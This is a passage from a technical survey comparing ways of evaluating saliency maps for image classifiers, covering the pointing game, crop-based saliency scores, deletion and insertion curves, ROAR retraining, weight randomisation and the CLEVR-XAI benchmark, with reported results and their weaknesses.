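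Fong and Vedaldi then tried to test the idea behind their method separately from its implementation. Replacing the grey square of ordinary occlusion with a blurred circle 35 pixels wide raised the score to 45.41%. Another version, which tried circles of several sizes, took the 10% that lowered the class score most and pointed to the centre of the smallest, scored 42.31%. They conclude that blurring and searching for a small region that strongly lowers the class score are both sound choices. The results slightly support blurring but do not show a benefit from preferring the smallest region, since that version did worse than ordinary occlusion.

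The 2019 extremal perturbations did better. The table gives the results Fong and colleagues report for all images in COCO and in PASCAL VOC, an older collection with 20 classes.

| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Plain gradient map | 76.3% | 72.3% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
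| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |

Extremal perturbations beat RISE in all four columns of the table, by 0.7 to 2.5 points. But the largest lead disappears if one uses the RISE result from Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed the method. They report 88.9% on VOC with ResNet-50, the same score as extremal perturbations, and their figure varied by about 0.6 points between runs. The two methods are therefore best regarded as roughly equal on this test. Hierarchical Perturbation was close behind, with 85.6% on VOC and 54.6% on COCO in the ResNet-50 tests by Cooper and colleagues.

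For this test, Fong and colleagues added up four masks, which covered 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image for VOC. For COCO, where the objects are smaller, they used areas of 1.8% to 10%. They then blurred the sum with a Gaussian whose width was 9% of the image's shorter side. The blur tends to move the peak towards the middle of the marked region, which probably helps. The areas reflect knowledge of how large the objects in each collection usually are, which a user with a single unfamiliar image may not have.

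### Cropping the image to the marked region

Dabkowski and Gal proposed a test that needs no boxes drawn by people. This is the saliency metric that appeared earlier in the comparison of replacements:

1. Find the tightest rectangle that contains the whole marked region, and crop the image to it.
2. Stretch the crop to the classifier's input size, ignoring its proportions.
3. Run the classifier on the crop and note the probability p of the requested class.
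4. Calculate s = log(a) − log(p), where a is the crop's share of the image area. If the crop covers less than 5% of the image, use 0.05 for a.

Lower scores are better. If the crop covers 20% of the image and the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.8, the score is log(0.2) − log(0.8) = −1.61 + 0.22 = −1.39. Cropping avoids filling the removed area with grey or blur, and it makes most adversarial artefacts useless because the pixels inside the rectangle keep their original colours.

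The score depends only on the ratio a/p, so a crop of 5% with a probability of 0.2 also scores −1.39, although the classifier is no longer confident. The 5% floor prevents extremely small crops from getting very good scores.

For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the masking network scored 0.318, close to the true object boxes at 0.284. Excitation backpropagation scored 0.415, the plain gradient 0.451, the centred box 0.645 and the whole image 1.366. Dabkowski and Gal conclude that the boxes from their masks are about as interpretable as the true boxes.

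These averages are positive because a few failures can outweigh many good crops. If nine crops score −1.39 and a tenth covers 20% of its image but gets a probability of 0.0001, the tenth scores 7.60 and the average rises to −0.49. A method can therefore improve its average more by avoiding complete failures than by shrinking its good crops.

The test also does not measure the shape of the mask inside the rectangle. Marking two opposite corners of a dog's box gives the same crop as marking the whole dog. If the evidence lies in two small regions at opposite ends of the image, the crop has to include nearly everything, and an accurate map gets a poor score. The test does not check what happens when the region is removed, either. The masking network has an advantage over the gradient because its training loss already contains −log(p) for the kept region and a penalty on area.

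In tests by Phang and colleagues, a simple centred crop covering half the image beat the masking network they had trained for a fixed ResNet-50, scoring −0.09 against 0.04 (lower is better). Their scores are generally lower than Dabkowski and Gal's, probably because they used images from ImageNet's training set, which classifiers tend to recognise with more confidence.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

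The deletion and insertion scores, introduced earlier with I-GOS, test the order in which a map ranks pixels. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the intact image and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each further quarter of the pixels disappears. The deletion score is the area under this curve, about 0.21. If another map gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, its score is about 0.51, which is worse.

Petsiuk and colleagues defined both scores in the RISE paper. Deletion sets pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image, because pixels added to a plain background can create new shapes, such as an oval patch that might look like a balloon. The paper compared four methods on ImageNet.

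| Method | Work per image | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8,000 runs (4,000 for VGG-16) | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 1,000 runs | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | One gradient pass | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window (occlusion) | 441 runs | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

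RISE had the best score in every column, but it used four to eight times as many classifier runs as LIME. Its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG-16 was only 0.003, about the same as the standard deviation between repeated runs of RISE (0.0025). Its lead in insertion was clearer, and was larger on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 even though RISE used half as many masks on VGG-16, so the number of classifier runs is unlikely to be the whole reason. LIME also gives every pixel in a superpixel the same weight, so the order in which pixels within a superpixel are deleted or inserted is arbitrary. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's weaker maps to its use of superpixels.

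This comparison includes neither the optimised mask nor the masking network. Cooper and colleagues later compared extremal perturbations, RISE and Hierarchical Perturbation on 1,000 random samples from each of two datasets, changing 1% of the pixels at a time.

| Method | Deletion, COCO | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, VOC | Insertion, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Perturbation | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
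| RISE | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Plain gradient map | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Extremal perturbations scored about the same as the plain gradient, although they had far outperformed it in the pointing game. This is probably because a few nearly binary masks distinguish only a few levels of importance, whereas these scores depend on the order of all the pixels. A mask can select the best possible 10% of the image and still rank the other 90% poorly.

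Insertion and deletion scores also favour different methods, so which method looks best depends on which score is reported. Hierarchical Perturbation had the best insertion scores of the nine methods in the full comparison, but five of the other eight had better deletion scores on VOC. Excitation backpropagation had the best deletion scores and some of the lowest insertion scores.

### Why the tests disagree

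Localisation and the pointing game score a map by how well it matches human expectations. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that correctly highlights the road scores lower, because the bounding box surrounds only the car. Cooper and colleagues make the same objection with a microwave that helps a classifier recognise a fridge, but they still consider the pointing game a reasonable proxy when the classifier is well trained. That seems fair for classifiers that rely mostly on objects, but the proxy fails for a classifier with an unexpected fault, which is where an explanation would be most useful.

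The two kinds of test conflict for the classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow. A map that marks the bear passes both object tests, but deleting its top pixels leaves the classifier's score high. Marking the snow instead gives excellent deletion and insertion scores but fails the object tests, so no improvement to either map could satisfy both kinds of test.

Deletion and insertion use the classifier's own responses, but they favour methods that resemble the test. RISE and the deletion score, for example, both set pixels to zero and average the class scores that result. Cooper and colleagues say they would expect Hierarchical Perturbation and RISE to do well because both perturb the input in a way comparable to the test. Fong and Vedaldi's masks are optimised for blur, so testing them with a constant colour also tests whether their results hold when pixels are replaced differently.

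The problems with replacements described earlier also affect these scores. Marking an object adds little to a map's score if the object resembles its replacement, and the probability may fall only because the half-edited image looks strange.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, recommend comparing every pixel-removal result with two extremes, a random order and an order found by searching for the fastest fall in the score. These would show how much of the available range a method covers. Petsiuk and colleagues include neither, so it is hard to judge whether the difference between 0.108 and 0.122 is large. The search would also need care, because it could find adversarial artefacts instead of evidence.

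Arras and colleagues also classify the tests by whether they keep the classifier and the images that were explained. The table adds what counts as a good result in each test.

| Test | Same classifier | Same images | A good map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Yes | Yes | Covers the labelled object |
| Pointing game | Yes | Yes | Has its peak on the labelled object |
| Deletion and insertion | Yes | No | Ranks pixels so that the score changes quickly |
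| Retraining after removal | No | No | Removes what a new classifier would need |
| Randomised weights | No | Yes | Changes when the classifier changes |
| CLEVR-XAI | Yes | Yes | Marks the objects that determine the answer |

A good score in any of these tests does not guarantee that a map helps people. Fel found attribution maps of little use to users in complex cases and considers two possible reasons. Vision networks may reason too differently from people for their maps to make sense, or the maps may give too little information because they show which regions a network uses but not what it detects there. If the second reason is correct, even a map with a perfect deletion score would not answer the user's main question.

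### Retraining after removal

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) tries to avoid testing a classifier on images unlike its training data. The procedure has the following steps:

1. Make a saliency map for every training image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 10%, with an uninformative value such as the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the edited images and measure its accuracy.
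4. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

The new classifier is trained on images with gaps, so gaps are no longer outside its training data. If its accuracy falls much more than it does with random removal, the parts removed using the map must have contained useful information. The test takes a lot of computation because each method needs a separate training run at every removal level.

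The retraining test that Phang and colleagues ran on their masking networks was ROAR. Accuracy fell more steeply for masks trained with a changing pool of classifiers than for masks trained with one fixed classifier. This casts doubt on ROAR as a test of explanations, because the masks from the changing pool are not meant to explain a particular classifier. Masks seem to score well on ROAR by finding all the useful information in an image.

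ROAR can also penalise a faithful map. Suppose a classifier recognises chocolate sauce only by the spoon, and a map correctly marks the spoon in every image. ROAR removes the spoons and trains a new classifier, which can learn to use the jar and remain accurate. The map would then score poorly, although it correctly described the original classifier.

### Randomising the classifier's weights

The weight-randomisation check described earlier tests whether a map depends on the classifier at all. If it does not, the map may show only the edges and shapes in the image. According to Cooper and colleagues, earlier research found that some methods that change the backpropagation rules, including guided backpropagation, have this problem and are in some cases no better than an edge detector.

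Fong and colleagues ran the check on extremal perturbations with VGG-16, starting from the last layer and working back to the first. They used the hybrid objective, which combines preservation and deletion. The masks changed substantially, but they showed this only with example pictures and did not measure the change.

Any method that searches with the classifier's own scores passes the weight-randomization check almost automatically, because random weights give random scores. A method that returned random noise would also pass. Passing is therefore little reason to trust a method, though the check can still expose a bad one.

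Methods with random steps need an extra control, because their maps vary between runs even when the classifier is unchanged. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, LIME's maps for ResNet-50 had an average similarity of only 0.56 between runs. If the similarity falls to 0.5 after the classifier is randomised, most of the difference may be ordinary variation. The test should therefore compare the fall in similarity with the variation between repeated runs.

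Another test uses the same classifier but changes the class being explained. Cooper and colleagues trained a small network to 97% accuracy on handwritten digits. They then took one image of each digit and used Hierarchical Perturbation to map the evidence in it for all ten classes. The maps differed sensibly between classes. In the image of a 0, for example, the map for "0" covered the whole ring, while the map for "9" covered only the upper curve. This shows that the method responds to the requested class, at least on simple images with plain backgrounds.

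### Images with known evidence

Researchers can avoid guessing what the correct map should be by constructing images in which only certain parts determine the answer. CLEVR-XAI does this with computer-generated scenes and questions about them. Each of its 10,000 images shows three to ten simple solids of varying colour, size, shape and material on a plain grey surface. A neural network receives an image and a question, such as "What colour is the small metal cube?", and chooses one of 28 answers.

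The program that generates each question also records which objects determine the answer, so Arras and colleagues know which pixels an explanation should mark. Their 39,761 simple questions each have one target object, and their 100,000 complex questions involve counting, comparing or locating several objects. The correct map for an image depends on the question, so a method cannot succeed by always marking the most prominent object.

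Relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy both measure how well a map picks out the correct objects. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total importance that falls on those objects. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's top N pixels that lie on the objects, where N is the number of pixels the objects occupy. If the objects occupy 400 pixels and 300 of the map's top 400 pixels are on them, the rank accuracy is 0.75. Unlike the overlap between boxes, mass accuracy can be high even if the map covers only part of an object.

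CLEVR-XAI uses the original network and unedited images, which avoids the main objections to ROAR and to deletion scores. Its weak point is the assumption that only the target objects matter. To find the small metal cube, a network may also have to rule out the other objects, so a faithful map could mark some of them. The plain background removes one source of misleading clues but also makes the scenes much simpler than photographs.

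Arras and colleagues compare ten methods, all but two of which compute a map directly from the network and one input. The exceptions, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, combine gradients from several noisy copies of the image. The benchmark leaves out LIME and RISE, which sample altered inputs, and masks optimised for each image, so its published ranking cannot be used to compare them.

Smaller tests with known answers cover some of these methods, including the earlier tests of LIME on transparent text classifiers and of selector networks on artificial data. Cooper and colleagues built a similar test for RISE and Hierarchical Perturbation. They drew a blurred spot, either 4 or 32 pixels wide, on a 256 × 256 image and used a "classifier" that adds up the pixel values, so the correct map is the spot itself. Hierarchical Perturbation produced a better map than RISE for both spot sizes, with far fewer masks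 than the 8,000 that RISE used.

The result for the small spot follows largely from the settings. RISE's standard grid has seven cells on each side, so one cell covers about 37 pixels, and adding more masks cannot make a 4-pixel spot look sharp. A sum is also the easiest classifier for a method that hides one place at a time, because no pixel can make up for the loss of another.
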